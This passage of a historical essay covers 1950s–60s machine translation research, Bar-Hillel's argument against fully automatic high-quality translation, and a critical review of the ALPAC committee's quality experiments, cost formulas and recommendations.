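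Ida Rhodes, a mathematician at the National Bureau of Standards, combined practical aims with serious grammatical analysis. Her program went through a Russian sentence word by word and used each word's form to predict what else the sentence would contain. It stored each prediction until it was fulfilled. If a required element, such as a verb, had not appeared by the end of the sentence, the program marked the translation as probably faulty. This partly addressed Oettinger's worry about mistakes that read smoothly, but it could catch only grammatical ones. When a word had several meanings, Rhodes's group expected to print them all. The House committee considered her method the most promising in the long run.

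### The systems in use

The Air Force supported the largest brute-force project. Gilbert King, who later joined IBM, had invented a glass disk ten inches across that held 550,000 Russian-English entries. By 1960 an experimental machine built around the disk could look up about 30 words a second, using the dictionary from Seattle. The output was still crude, even though King had largely removed what had looked in 1954 like the main limit on machine translation, the size of the dictionary.

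A later version, the Mark II, translated Russian for years at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division. The division had people post-edit the output, according to the National Academies' ALPAC report.

Georgetown's system did more analysis. It identified the forms of words and any idioms, then the relations between neighbouring words, such as an adjective's agreement with its noun, and finally the subject, predicate and clauses. In 1960 its dictionary had 10,800 entries, compared with 250 in the demonstration. The university installed the system in 1963 at the Italian laboratory of Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation. In 1964 it installed the system for the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose scientists used it at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

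The builders differed in how they rated their own work. King told Congress that he did not need perfect accuracy but, as a scientist, would want output "somewhat better than we are getting now". Cannon expected Rhodes's program to produce "pidgin English" that would still give readers the correct meaning.

Ariadne Lukjanow, who led one of Georgetown's four teams, was far more confident. In April 1959 a newspaper quoted her as saying that a trial on a completely random article had proved machine translation was "no longer a theory but an accomplished fact". Dostert had also used the phrase "accomplished fact" in his forecast five years earlier.

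Bar-Hillel wanted to see a full report of that trial because he had heard about a less impressive demonstration by the same team, which he had not attended. For most of the texts in that demonstration, the team had already entered the words and programmed the sentence structures. When it had entered only the words of a text, the English was sometimes ungrammatical, and someone who compared it with the Russian found one or two serious errors. Bar-Hillel described two ways to settle the matter, neither of which the team had used. Outsiders could choose a large and varied set of texts and compare the output with a human translation, or the team could publish its program.

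Dostert asked the House committee to have a random text translated and judged by a qualified chemist. The committee printed the result but still concluded that the data were insufficient.

Michael Zarechnak, whose Georgetown team developed the system that went into use, later directed the translation service at Oak Ridge. He told Lehmann and Stachowitz, in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, that American scientists readily understood even crude translations of Russian articles. He was not a neutral witness, but Bar-Hillel agreed that an expert could usually, with effort, get the gist of word-for-word output. Hutchins's *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* says that the quality of both operational systems was disappointing, but that they satisfied many recipients who needed information fast.

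### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel accepted crude translations for people who could use them, but he objected to the pursuit of fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT). He thought it kept sponsors waiting for a perfect system when they could already have had a partial one. He had considered FAHQT out of reach since his first survey, and in an appendix to the new one, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he tried to prove it using one example sentence.

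The sentence "The box was in the pen" comes from a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. English readers choose the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. A translator has to choose as well, because other languages are very unlikely to have one word for both.

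Grammar cannot settle which sense of "pen" is meant, because both are nouns and either fits the sentence. Nearby words often do settle such choices, as Bar-Hillel had emphasised in 1951, but he now showed how they can mislead. Some researchers hoped to use a thesaurus, which groups words by topic, so that "inkstand" would indicate the writing kind of pen. This method gives the correct French word, *plume*, for "The pen was in the inkstand", but it also gives *plume* for "The inkstand was in the pen", which is wrong. The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are present cannot distinguish them.

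Weaver had argued that a wide enough window of text would always make a word's meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, because they bring knowledge to the text. They know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen but small enough for a playpen. The story never mentions these sizes, so a machine could store the whole paragraph, or even a book, and still lack the fact it needed.

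When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

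This part of the argument is weak, for a reason Bar-Hillel himself gave. People infer all those facts about chairs when needed from the one fact that there are eight, rather than storing each of them, and he accepted that one could imagine a machine doing the same. An infinite number of facts therefore does not require an infinite encyclopedia. His other point still stands, which is that nobody had seriously proposed a scheme for making a machine draw the right inference at the right moment.

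That observation supports the claim that no program existing in 1960 could choose the right meaning of "pen", except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example. He made a good case for this, and none of the systems then in use was a counterexample. But he also claimed that no "imaginable" program could do it, and that FAHQT was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He had no separate argument for these broader claims beyond the difficulty of imagining how anyone would do it.

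His own survey was more cautious in places. In its conclusion he wrote only that "at present" no one knew how to build machines with such knowledge. He also wrote that machines unable to learn would never translate consistently well, but he deliberately left speculation about learning machines out of the survey. This left open whether a machine that could learn would succeed where the programs he knew had failed.

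He admitted that he did not know how often sentences like his occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He thought that even rare cases defeated FAHQT, because someone would have to check every text for them. This standard is demanding, since human translators also make mistakes and he had defined high quality by the average translator. A program could in principle get every "pen" wrong and still match that average by making fewer mistakes elsewhere. He did not count either kind of mistake, so his example shows a gap but not its size.

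Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers might underestimate how much work remained. He considered a Russian sentence of twenty words, with tens of thousands of possible combinations of English equivalents. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3^4, or 81, combinations remain. Measured by combinations eliminated, the work is more than 99 percent done, but a fifth of the words are still undecided. Bar-Hillel expected these harder words to take many times the effort already spent.

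As in 1952, his practical advice was to combine machines with human editors. He thought that, with enough coordination, such translation centres could be set up within three to five years and compete on cost after a short period of subsidy. The Georgetown and IBM researchers had given the same interval in 1954 for a much more ambitious goal. He admitted that a related estimate elsewhere in the survey was "somewhat irrational", because it depended on so many unmeasured factors.

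### The replies and the "semantic barrier"

Bar-Hillel had circulated an earlier version of the argument in 1959, and the Cambridge group tested his examples on people. In *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) first read the sentences about the box and the inkstand to eight listeners without any context. One insisted that an inkstand could not possibly be in a pen, and others asked what sort of pen was meant. So people do not always find the right meaning of an isolated sentence automatically either, but Bar-Hillel's claim was about readers who had the rest of the story.

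Other researchers distrusted invented examples altogether. A report that Bar-Hillel attributed to Kenneth Harper, a consultant to RAND, dismissed invented counterexamples to its rules unless they turned up in real texts. Asking for real examples was fair for people who wanted to translate physics papers, and Bar-Hillel offered to provide them. He said that if any group published its full program, it should take no more than a week to find a printed Russian sentence that the program would get wrong. One such sentence would refute a claim to perfection, but it would be little help to a physicist deciding whether the output was worth reading.

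Zbigniew Pankowicz, an Air Force engineer, later wrote in his evaluation of Lehmann and Stachowitz's study that the "all-or-nothing attitude" had probably done as much damage as the early promises of quick solutions. The criticism applies better to researchers who insisted on perfect translation than to Bar-Hillel, who had urged them to accept less.

Yngve had held out longer than most, but he came to agree with Bar-Hillel about the obstacle. In a lecture of November 1963, published as *Implications of Mechanical Translation Research* (1964), he said the field had come up against a "semantic barrier". Even when a program could analyse the grammar of a sentence, too many ambiguities remained, and translations would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" the text. He said he meant "understand" literally. Speakers leave out what they assume their listeners know, so a single word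 to his wife on a walk might convey what would take several paragraphs to explain to a stranger.

At first, he and his colleagues had hoped to get the meaning across and feared that correct grammar and style would be too difficult. Now they thought they could manage grammar and even some of the style, but were very worried about meaning.

Yngve reported that many former researchers were giving up because they thought machines that understood were too remote a possibility, but that he and some others were "pressing forward undaunted". As one example, he cited Jared Darlington's programs, which turned arguments in restricted English into logical symbols and tested whether the conclusions followed. In one argument, a man decides not to have his old car fixed, because a chain of consequences would leave him stuck at his parents' house instead of travelling to Canada. The argument had to be reworded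 by hand before the program could accept it, with changes as small as inserting "then". Even so, it was an easier case than Bar-Hillel's, because the man states all his premises, while the story about little John leaves out the premise a translator needs, that toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens.

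## How ALPAC tested translation quality

In 1960 Burton Adkinson of the NSF wanted someone to measure the quality of machine output before anyone drew conclusions about it. Four years later the sponsors arranged for this. The Department of Defense, the NSF and the CIA had formed a joint group to coordinate the research they paid for, and the group wanted independent technical advice. In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the NSF, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to set up an advisory committee. The committee, ALPAC, first met in April 1964, with John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, as chairman. In his covering letter to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), Pierce wrote that the members soon encountered "many strongly held but often conflicting opinions" about the promise of machine translation.

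### The members and the witnesses

Two members had worked on machine translation themselves. David Hays came from the RAND Corporation, and Anthony Oettinger had led the Harvard group and testified to Congress in 1960. Hutchins writes that both had stopped because they were disillusioned with the field's progress. The other members were John Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett, and the computer scientist Alan Perlis. (Hockett resigned in December 1964, before the committee wrote its report.)

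Hays and Oettinger knew the systems well and no longer had projects to defend. But they were not entirely neutral, because people who have given up on a field may want to believe they were right to leave.

The committee listed seventeen witnesses, who appeared between June 1964 and March 1965. Several were translators or ran translation services. The researchers included Gilbert King, who had invented the Air Force's glass-disk dictionary, and Paul Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration and now worked for the Bunker-Ramo Corporation. King said that his new employer, Itek, planned a translation service with post-editing, but Garvin and J. C. R. Licklider of IBM said they would not advise their companies to start one.

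Nobody on the list came from Georgetown, or from Oak Ridge or Euratom, where scientists were using Georgetown's system. The committee therefore did not hear in person from the readers who, Michael Zarechnak later said, were content with crude translations.

### How Carroll set up his experiment

The committee found that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so Carroll tried to develop one. Psychologists had been working on the problem for some years. *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Miller and Beebe-Center, 1956) said that a good translation should preserve the exact meaning of the original. Since there was no accepted definition of meaning, the paper suggested substitutes, such as the opinions of several competent judges.

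*Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments* (Pfafflin, 1965) reports an experiment at Bell Laboratories. People read machine translations of some passages from a Russian engineering journal and human translations of others, then answered questions that tested their understanding. Carroll objected that this method requires new questions for every translation. A translation could then score well just because its questions were easy.

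In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) also considered whether something simpler, like counting words, could replace human judges. He argued that anyone who had such a measure could presumably also use it to produce the translations, so using it to evaluate them would be circular.

The sponsors had obtained nine translations of *Machine and Thought*, a Russian book on cybernetics published in 1960. Carroll used the six complete ones, three by people and three by machines. One of the human translations was published and supposedly careful. The other two were quick versions, which the translators had probably dictated as they read. Carroll didn't identify the machine systems, calling them only Programs A, B and C.

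He took four passages from the book, on logic, the origin of cybernetics, the technical basis of cybernetics, and the human behaviour that a machine cannot reproduce. He drew 36 sentences at random from each, or 144 in all, after excluding those with formulas or tables. He also excluded any sentence that a translator had carelessly left out or left incomplete, because he thought managers could control carelessness. Omissions are also errors, so this exclusion probably made the human translations look slightly better than they were.

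Eighteen of the readers were Harvard science and mathematics students who knew no Russian and had high scores for verbal ability. Another eighteen were good readers of scientific Russian, mostly teachers or graduate students of the language. Each reader rated all 144 sentences but saw each one in only one of the six translations. Three readers from each group rated each translation of a sentence, which gave 2,592 intelligibility ratings per group.

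The readers trained for an hour on sentences from a fifth passage. They then worked through three sessions of about 90 minutes, with the sentences in random order. They knew that some of the translations came from machines, but Carroll did not tell them which.

Carroll made the intelligibility scale by sorting about 200 translated sentences into nine piles, which he judged to be equally spaced, and writing a description of each. A 9 meant the sentence read like ordinary text. A 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study, but would then be fairly confident of it. A 1 meant no amount of study would make the sentence understandable.

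Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Readers first understood what they could from the translation, then read the original and rated how much it added, on a similar scale. A high rating for "informativeness" meant low fidelity. For example, if a reader understood "she is a doll" from the translation and then found that the original meant "there is a doll", they would give the original a high rating.

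The students could not read the Russian, so for this step Carroll gave them a new English translation by two Harvard specialists. He had planned to use the published translation but found questionable and possibly misleading passages in it. The students' fidelity ratings depend on the accuracy of the new translation, which nobody rated.

### What the readers reported

The readers without Russian gave these average ratings for intelligibility:

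| Translation | Average, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quick | 8.21 |
| Human, quick (a different translator) | 7.36 |
| Program B | 5.72 |
| Program A | 5.50 |
| Program C | 4.73 |

All three human translations did better than all three machine translations, by margins too large to be due to chance. The machine translations scored near the middle of the scale, where a reader has to study a sentence to get the general idea. Readers also took about twice as long to read and rate a machine-translated sentence as a human-translated one. Raters who knew Russian gave slightly higher ratings, but Carroll had told them to use their Russian to work out what each sentence meant.

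The test could also distinguish one human translator from another. The weaker of the two quick translations was significantly worse than the other human translations, while the better one was about as good as the published version.

Scores for individual human and machine sentences overlapped much more than the averages did. One sentence in the book meant "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton". The published translation had "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", and Program A produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine". The students gave the human version 8.33 for intelligibility and the machine version 7.00. But they rated the informativeness of the correct version, meaning how much it added to the translation, at 5.67 after the human version and only 2.00 after the machine's. Program A's translation was clumsier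 than the published one but more faithful. Program C's version ended with "automatic/slot mach. machine" and got 2.67 for intelligibility.

A demonstration of only the machines' best sentences could therefore have looked almost as good as human work. Random sampling prevented this. Carroll estimated that even 36 random sentences from a translation, with three readers rating each, would give an average with a standard error of about 0.17 points, a tenth of the gap between the worst human translation and the best program. He added that such a test would surely distinguish human from machine translations "for a long time to come".

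### Did intelligibility stand in for fidelity?

On average, the translations that read best were also the most faithful, and the correlation was nearly perfect. Carroll suggested that for practical purposes it might be enough to ask intelligent readers how clear a translation was, without consulting the original. He still thought it desirable to check fidelity, in case a particular translator or program was prone to inaccuracy.

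But this correlation was between averages for only six translations. The three human translations scored high on both measures and the three machine translations scored low on both, which alone would produce a strong correlation. Carroll found many individual sentences that did not fit the pattern, such as the published translator's fluent but mistaken sentence about automata.

Carroll's method may also have strengthened the correlation. If a reader can make little sense of a translation, the original will usually seem very informative, even if the translation contained all the right words. Each reader also rated the fidelity of sentences he had already rated for intelligibility. Balkan, Jäschke and colleagues (1991), in *Declarative Evaluation of an MT system*, adapted Carroll's method to test a commercial program. People in their trials said their intelligibility ratings had strongly influenced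 their later accuracy ratings, so Balkan and colleagues handed out clean copies of the text for the second rating.

The correlation was plausible for the programs of the time, which often failed at grammar and meaning together, but it would not necessarily hold for later ones. A test of intelligibility alone would also have given high scores to the smooth but inaccurate output that Oettinger had warned Congress about.

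### How far the experiment can be trusted

The experiment provided much stronger evidence than the 1954 demonstration. The programs' developers did not choose the sentences, several trained readers rated each version, and Carroll published the passages and the scales so that others could check his work.

The readers could often have guessed which sentences came from machines from phrases such as "slot mach. machine", which no human translator would write. Any prejudice against machines could therefore have affected their ratings. Such prejudice is unlikely to explain the whole gap in ratings, because the machine sentences also took longer to read.

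Carroll showed the sentences out of context because he thought a translation should at least convey the core meaning of each sentence on its own. Balkan and colleagues, who kept their own texts whole, thought this had probably lowered Carroll's intelligibility scores. It is hard to say whether it hurt the human or the machine translations more. Readers of a whole article can use one sentence to work out another, which would help most with garbled output. But human translators also use context, for example to choose the right pronoun, and a reader of isolated sentences may not notice when a program chooses the wrong one. Decades later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk argued for judging whole documents, as the industry news site Slator reported, and there is now evidence that rating sentences in isolation favours machines.

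All the sentences came from one Russian book. The scores varied little between the four passages, so the result probably holds for the rest of the book. But it doesn't show how the programs would have done on chemistry papers, or how any program would have done on French. The committee needed a second kind of evidence to draw conclusions about scientific Russian in general.

### The reading tests

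That evidence came from David Orr and Victor Small at the American Institutes for Research, who tested whether scientists could get information out of whole articles. ALPAC used their preliminary report of June 1965. The final version, *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (Orr and Small, 1967), covers physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering.

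The test used 11 to 13 journal articles in each field, about 20,000 words per field. Each article came in three versions: a human translation checked by an expert, raw output from the Air Force's Mark II, and the same output after the Air Force had post-edited it. The readers were 384 advanced graduate students at about thirty universities. Each student read a third of the material in each version, so differences in ability between students mattered less.

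The students answered around 200 multiple-choice questions with the text in front of them. Compared with their results on human translations, they lost this much:

| Field and output | Fewer correct answers | More time | Fewer correct answers per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 9.5% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| Physics, post-edited | 3.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Earth sciences, raw | 15.7% | 26.4% | 32.3% |
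| Earth sciences, post-edited | 4.7% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| Electrical engineering, raw | 17.1% | 14.9% | 27.0% |
| Electrical engineering, post-edited | 3.7% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

ALPAC reported results only for physics and earth sciences, and two of its earth science figures look wrong. It gave the loss in "comprehension level" as 25 percent for raw output and 23 percent for post-edited output. In physics, "comprehension level" matches the number of correct answers per ten minutes, which depends on both accuracy and speed. ALPAC also reported that readers of post-edited earth science were 5 percent less accurate and 11 percent slower. Their loss should then have been about 15 percent (0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.85), and the final version gives 15.4 percent. The same calculation for raw output gives a loss of about 34 percent, close to the final version's 32.3 percent.

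The error may have been in the preliminary report or in ALPAC's copying. The printed figures suggested that post-editing hardly helped earth scientists, but the final figures show that it removed about half of the loss.

The losses in accuracy were smaller than one might expect from Carroll's ratings. In physics, students answered 76 percent of the questions correctly from raw output and 84 percent from human translations. But random guessing would have produced 25 percent, and no group answered the questions without a text, so we don't know how many the students could have answered from what they already knew. Correcting only for guessing raises the loss in electrical engineering from 17 percent to about 28 percent.

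The questions also favoured the human translations because the testers had based the questions on them. One physics question used the human translator's terms "preferential orientation" and "substrate", where the machine translation had "predominant orientation" and "sublayer". Readers of the machine translation had to recognise that the terms matched. This cannot account for the whole difference in accuracy, because accuracy fell almost as much on questions that required inference.

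Some of the mistakes came from typing errors in the input rather than from the program. In the electrical engineering articles, an expert found 432 cases where the program had left a word in Russian because someone had misspelled it when typing in the text.

Orr and Small concluded that the raw translations were "surprisingly good" and suggested that practice in reading them might replace expensive post-editing. ALPAC cited the same study after stating that raw output "makes slow and painful reading". The two judgements are compatible because the students found most of the information but took longer to find it.

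The extra time readers needed for machine translations depended on the test. Carroll's readers took about twice as long over isolated machine-translated sentences, while students working on whole articles took 15 to 27 percent longer. The students' time included answering questions, which would reduce the percentage difference, and they had context to help them. ALPAC used Carroll's figure when it estimated the cost of unedited machine output to readers.

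A smaller test compared post-edited Air Force translations with human ones from the Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation agency. Science editors and the owner of a translation company ranked ten unmarked documents by the quality of the writing, according to instructions published by the National Academies. The owner did not read Russian, and the only question in the instructions was "how does the stuff read?" The human translations ranked higher, but the test measured only intelligibility, not fidelity to the originals.

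### The four samples and the sentences of 1954

ALPAC also let readers judge for themselves. It printed passages from a Russian article on space biology as four systems had translated them since November 1964:

- Garvin's system at Bunker-Ramo printed alternatives for the reader to choose from, such as "onion/bow" in a list of plants.
- The system from Computer Concepts, a company founded by the former Georgetown researcher Peter Toma, left many words in Russian. Its list of laboratory animals included "sea SVINKI", which are guinea pigs.
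- The Air Force's system got the guinea pigs right but turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics".
- Georgetown's system, as installed at Euratom, had "the maritime piglets".

Hutchins supposes that these were the systems in Carroll's experiment, but neither Carroll nor ALPAC confirmed this, and the samples came from a different text. ALPAC called the samples typical without explaining how it had chosen the article.

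The committee also had counts of post-editors' corrections. In three of four articles that IBM studied, words with several meanings were the most common problem. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little counted 7,573 corrections to about 200 pages of Air Force output. Missing articles ("a" and "the") made up 19 percent of them, and other missing words 16 percent. Such counts are a poor measure of harm, because a missing "the" counts as much as writing "cage" instead of "cell".

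ALPAC then printed eleven sentences from the 1954 demonstration, including "TNT is produced from coal", and called the comparison "instructive" because the earlier translations were more readable than the later ones. The printed examples do show this, but the longest of the eleven sentences has ten words, while the space biology article opens with a sentence of more than fifty words in Georgetown's version.

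Hutchins considers the comparison a major flaw in ALPAC's method. Unlike the 1954 program, the later systems were for general use and had to translate an article they had not been prepared for, with no additions to their dictionaries. ALPAC also did not mention that two of the four systems, from Bunker-Ramo and Computer Concepts, were still experimental prototypes. This omission was unfair to their makers but made little difference to the overall results, because the mistranslations involving cages and piglets came from the two systems in regular use.

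The best defence of ALPAC is that it warned that demonstrations can mislead. It described the 1954 material as "simple, or selected, text", and said that such early translations had been "deceptively encouraging", while translations of general scientific text had been "uniformly discouraging". Pierce made the same point in 1966 when he asked for money for research on language. He wanted the work done on a large scale because "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past".

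An early draft of the report supports this reading. In it, the NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing (1965) had already written the comparison but left blanks for the examples, with a note to add "good, early Georgetown results". The members therefore chose the sentences to illustrate a conclusion they had already reached, which is acceptable for an illustration but means that the sentences were not separate evidence. The draft also defended the pioneers against a commentator who had called them "charlatans and crooks", but the committee later cut this passage.

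The comparison was sound as a lesson about demonstrations, and Garvin's own account of how he fitted the codes to the sentences supports this. But it was badly misleading as a measure of progress, because a hurried reader could conclude that machine translation had got worse in ten years. Testing that conclusion would have required running the old and new systems on the same text. The 1954 program could not have translated even the first sentence about space biology, because its dictionary was tiny.

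## ALPAC's economic case and its recommendations

Carroll's ratings showed that machine translations were worse than human ones, but a bad translation can still be worth having if it is cheap or quick. Whether the government should keep paying for the research also depended on its purpose. ALPAC held that an agency could justify funding research either because it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or because it had "a clear promise of effecting early cost reductions", improving performance or meeting an operational need. The committee found that the sponsors had funded machine translation mostly for practical reasons, and judged it on those terms.

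ALPAC's choice to judge machine translation as a practical investment rather than as science largely decided its verdict. The committee thought the research had done well scientifically. Programs that analysed ordinary sentences had revealed much more grammatical ambiguity than linguists expected, and the committee thought this had helped to start a revolution in linguistics. But to succeed as a practical investment, machine translation had to beat human translators at 1964 prices.

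Research with a practical aim that might take decades did not fit either justification well. In a letter that ALPAC printed, Yngve told Pierce he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge. ALPAC agreed that researchers should continue "in the name of science", but saw no foreseeable improvement in practical translation that could justify the work.

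### Whether translators were scarce

In 1951 Bar-Hillel had cited a shortage of expert bilinguals as a reason to want machine translation. ALPAC found no shortage of translators into English. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which at the time had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), the government's translation agency, had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month.

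Forty-five information centres, most of them in government, had told a House committee that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC asked them again and received 25 replies. Nine clearly confirmed the problem, but seven of them blamed a lack of authorised posts and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. ALPAC called this a budget problem that research could not solve. But research that made translation cheaper would help an office that could not afford more translators.

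Government research administrators, who met in Washington in January 1967 to discuss the report, also disputed the surplus. *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation* (Titus, 1967) reports their view that skilled technical translators were, if anything, scarce, and that the Air Force had advertised nationwide for two translators and failed to find them. Titus added that the 500 included freelancers who could not take full-time jobs, immigrants on visitors' visas, and bilingual people whom nobody had tested on technical documents. These objections weaken the Employment Service's figure more than the one from JPRS, which had signed up its translators. Still, only about 35 percent of what JPRS published in 1964 was scientific or technical, so many of its idle contractors may not have been able to translate a physics paper.

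Idle translators show only that demand was low at the prices they charged. The CIA had told Congress that Americans translated about 7 percent of Soviet scientific writing, and ALPAC thought that much of the rest did not merit translation. It cited a study in which referees for American journals assessed translated Soviet articles. They would have accepted 31 percent of those from a physiology journal and 23 percent from a biophysics journal, but 76 percent from a cancer journal. A programme that supplied free translations received five times as many requests as it could meet. ALPAC dismissed this, arguing that people will ask for almost unlimited amounts of anything free. That is reasonable, but the requests also suggest that much cheaper translations would have found more readers.

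### Speed and price

The Air Force's machine translation service took 109 days on average to deliver a document, or 44 days for urgent ones. Its outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every thousand Russian words, which comes to about 75 days for a typical document of 8,000 words. JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

Most of the delay in the Air Force's service came from queues, post-editing, and assembling the final copy with its figures and equations. The computer translated about 7,600 words an hour, so it needed only about an hour for a typical document. Post-editing and assembly also made up more than 70 percent of the cost. A better program would therefore have made little difference unless its output was good enough to use without editing.

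Federal agencies paid between $9 and $66 per thousand words for translations. For Russian, ALPAC's main figures were:

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force, in-house translators | $40 |
| Air Force, post-edited machine output | $36 |
| Air Force, outside contractors | $33 |
| JPRS | $21.60 |

ALPAC was "at a loss to understand" why the Air Force did not use JPRS, which it said would do the work for less than half the price. The price comparison was wrong, because JPRS charged $16 per thousand *English* words, and ALPAC itself assumed that a Russian text grows by 35 percent in English. Adjusted for that growth, the JPRS price was about 60 percent of the Air Force's figure for machine translation. But the Air Force's figure left out overheads and equipment costs, so the true gap was larger than 40 percent.

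### The cost of slow reading

Unedited machine output cost only $7.63 per thousand Russian words, about a third of the JPRS price. ALPAC argued that this saving was often an illusion because readers lost time deciphering the text, and an agency pays for its readers' time. Its formula for the saving was:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

The symbols and ALPAC's values for them were:

- S is the saving from using machine output, in dollars per thousand words.
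- C_H is the cost of human translation, $21.60.
- C_M is the cost of machine translation, $7.63. This includes $4.09 for typing in the Russian, $3.21 for the machine and $0.33 for typing out the English.
- W is the cost of a reader's time, $10 an hour.
- N is the number of readers.
- T_H is the time it takes to read a thousand words of human translation, 0.08 hours.
- T_M is the time for a thousand words of machine output, 0.16 hours, because Carroll's readers had taken about twice as long over it.

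The machine saves the agency $13.97 on the translation, but each reader then wastes 80 cents' worth of time. The agency therefore comes out ahead only if there are fewer than about 17.5 readers (13.97 ÷ 0.80), a break-even point that Hutchins rounds to 20.

ALPAC then had to estimate how many people read a translation. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90 percent of the documents it had translated. ALPAC counted every copy as a reader and concluded that an agency that needed 11 million Russian words translated a year would lose more than $1.2 million by switching from JPRS to raw machine output. But many people who receive a document never read it. ALPAC knew this, since it recommended investigating translations "that are never read". If only ten of the 175 recipients read each document, raw output would have saved $5.97 per thousand words.

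The break-even point also depends heavily on the other values. This table changes one of them at a time:

| Change to ALPAC's figures | Break-even number of readers |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| Machine output takes 27% longer to read, instead of 100% | 64.7 |
| Readers' time costs $5 an hour | 34.9 |
| Readers' time costs $20 an hour | 8.7 |
| Machine translation is free | 27.0 |
| Human translation costs $33, the contractors' price | 31.7 |

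Even free machine translation would have raised the break-even point only to 27 readers, because the readers' time was the larger expense. The break-even point therefore depended heavily on the estimate of reading time. ALPAC used Carroll's figure for isolated sentences, but Orr and Small's physics students, who read whole articles as an analyst would, took only about 27 percent longer with raw output. They were also less accurate with it. If we count the extra time per correct answer, about 41 percent, the break-even point is about 43 readers.

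The calculation contains two smaller mistakes that shift the result in opposite directions. ALPAC divided a $12,000 salary by 220 working days and got $60 a day, but the answer is $54.55. Correcting this raises the break-even point to about 19 readers. ALPAC also combined costs per thousand Russian words with reading times per thousand English words. Correcting both mistakes gives about 14 readers.

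The formula assumes that the agency would otherwise buy a human translation, so it doesn't apply to an article that would otherwise go untranslated. It also ignores the harm from mistranslations and the value of getting a text sooner. ALPAC accepted that raw output might be economical for documents with few readers, but doubted there were enough of these to justify a computer facility.

### The post-editing trial

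Post-editing would spare readers from slowly reading raw machine translations, but a person had to do it. ALPAC sent 23 translators two excerpts from *Machine and Thought*, the book Carroll had used. The translators timed themselves translating one excerpt (1,135 words) from scratch and post-editing a machine translation of the other (765 words). Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one placed it between "easier" and "the same".

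The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks, but the four fastest translators produced 34 percent less when post-editing, and the four slowest produced 37 percent more. Some of this was probably chance, because when translators are ranked by their speed on one short excerpt, those who happened to have a good day will tend to do worse on the next task, whatever it is. The trial also did not measure quality, so we don't know whether the translators who gained speed lost accuracy.

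In the body of its report, ALPAC said that post-editing had taken as long as translation, and expressed surprise that people would accept less money for it. It quoted at length from an unhappy post-editor, who had spent at least as much time editing as translating would have taken, and who compared the machine's output to "pidgin English". It did not mention there that opinions were evenly divided or that slower translators had gained.

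Readers could assume that Robert Beyer was one of the 23, but the quotation came from an article he had published in *Physics Today* in January 1965. Pierce's draft of May 1965, issued under the name of the NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing, already contained the quotation. The draft also stated that post-editing took longer than translation, which the committee corrected to "as long as" in the final version. ALPAC was not dishonest, because it introduced the quotation as a likely "initial reaction", but it gave one man's complaint more prominence than the results of its own trial.

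### What the committee recommended

ALPAC recommended spending in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which could include experiments in machine translation. ALPAC wanted the government to support this work as science, without expecting practical translations from it. The second was improving translation in general, through practical ways to measure quality, studies of what caused delays, faster methods for human translators, better reference works, and comparisons of the cost and speed of different machine aids.

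The committee was impressed by a German military translation agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document for a human translator. In an experiment there, the glossary reduced errors by a third, and translators working without it took 66 percent longer on average. ALPAC estimated that this kind of system would cost about $310,000 for 11 million words and rated its quality "excellent". But only four translators had taken part in the experiment, and the committee admitted that it did not know what such systems actually cost. This was much weaker evidence than it had demanded before it would accept raw machine output.

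ALPAC also suggested teaching Russian to the people who read the most translations, because studies indicated that scientists could learn to read papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. Its cost table listed this option at zero. At $10 an hour, 200 hours for each of 50 analysts would be a one-time cost of $100,000, not including the teachers' pay, which still compares well with $240,000 a year for JPRS translations. But ALPAC did not account for how slowly the newly trained analysts might read Russian, although slow reading was its main economic objection to machine output.

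The report gave no sum for either area. Before publication, some of those involved feared that people would read it as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics as well. Pierce therefore wrote a statement for a covering letter of July 1966, estimating that good research would cost $600,000 to $700,000 a year at each of four or five centres, or $2.5 million to $3 million altogether. ALPAC calculated that the government had spent an average of about $2 million a year on machine translation and related work. So the committee wanted the government to spend at least as much on language research as before, but for different reasons.

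### Objections to the committee's scope

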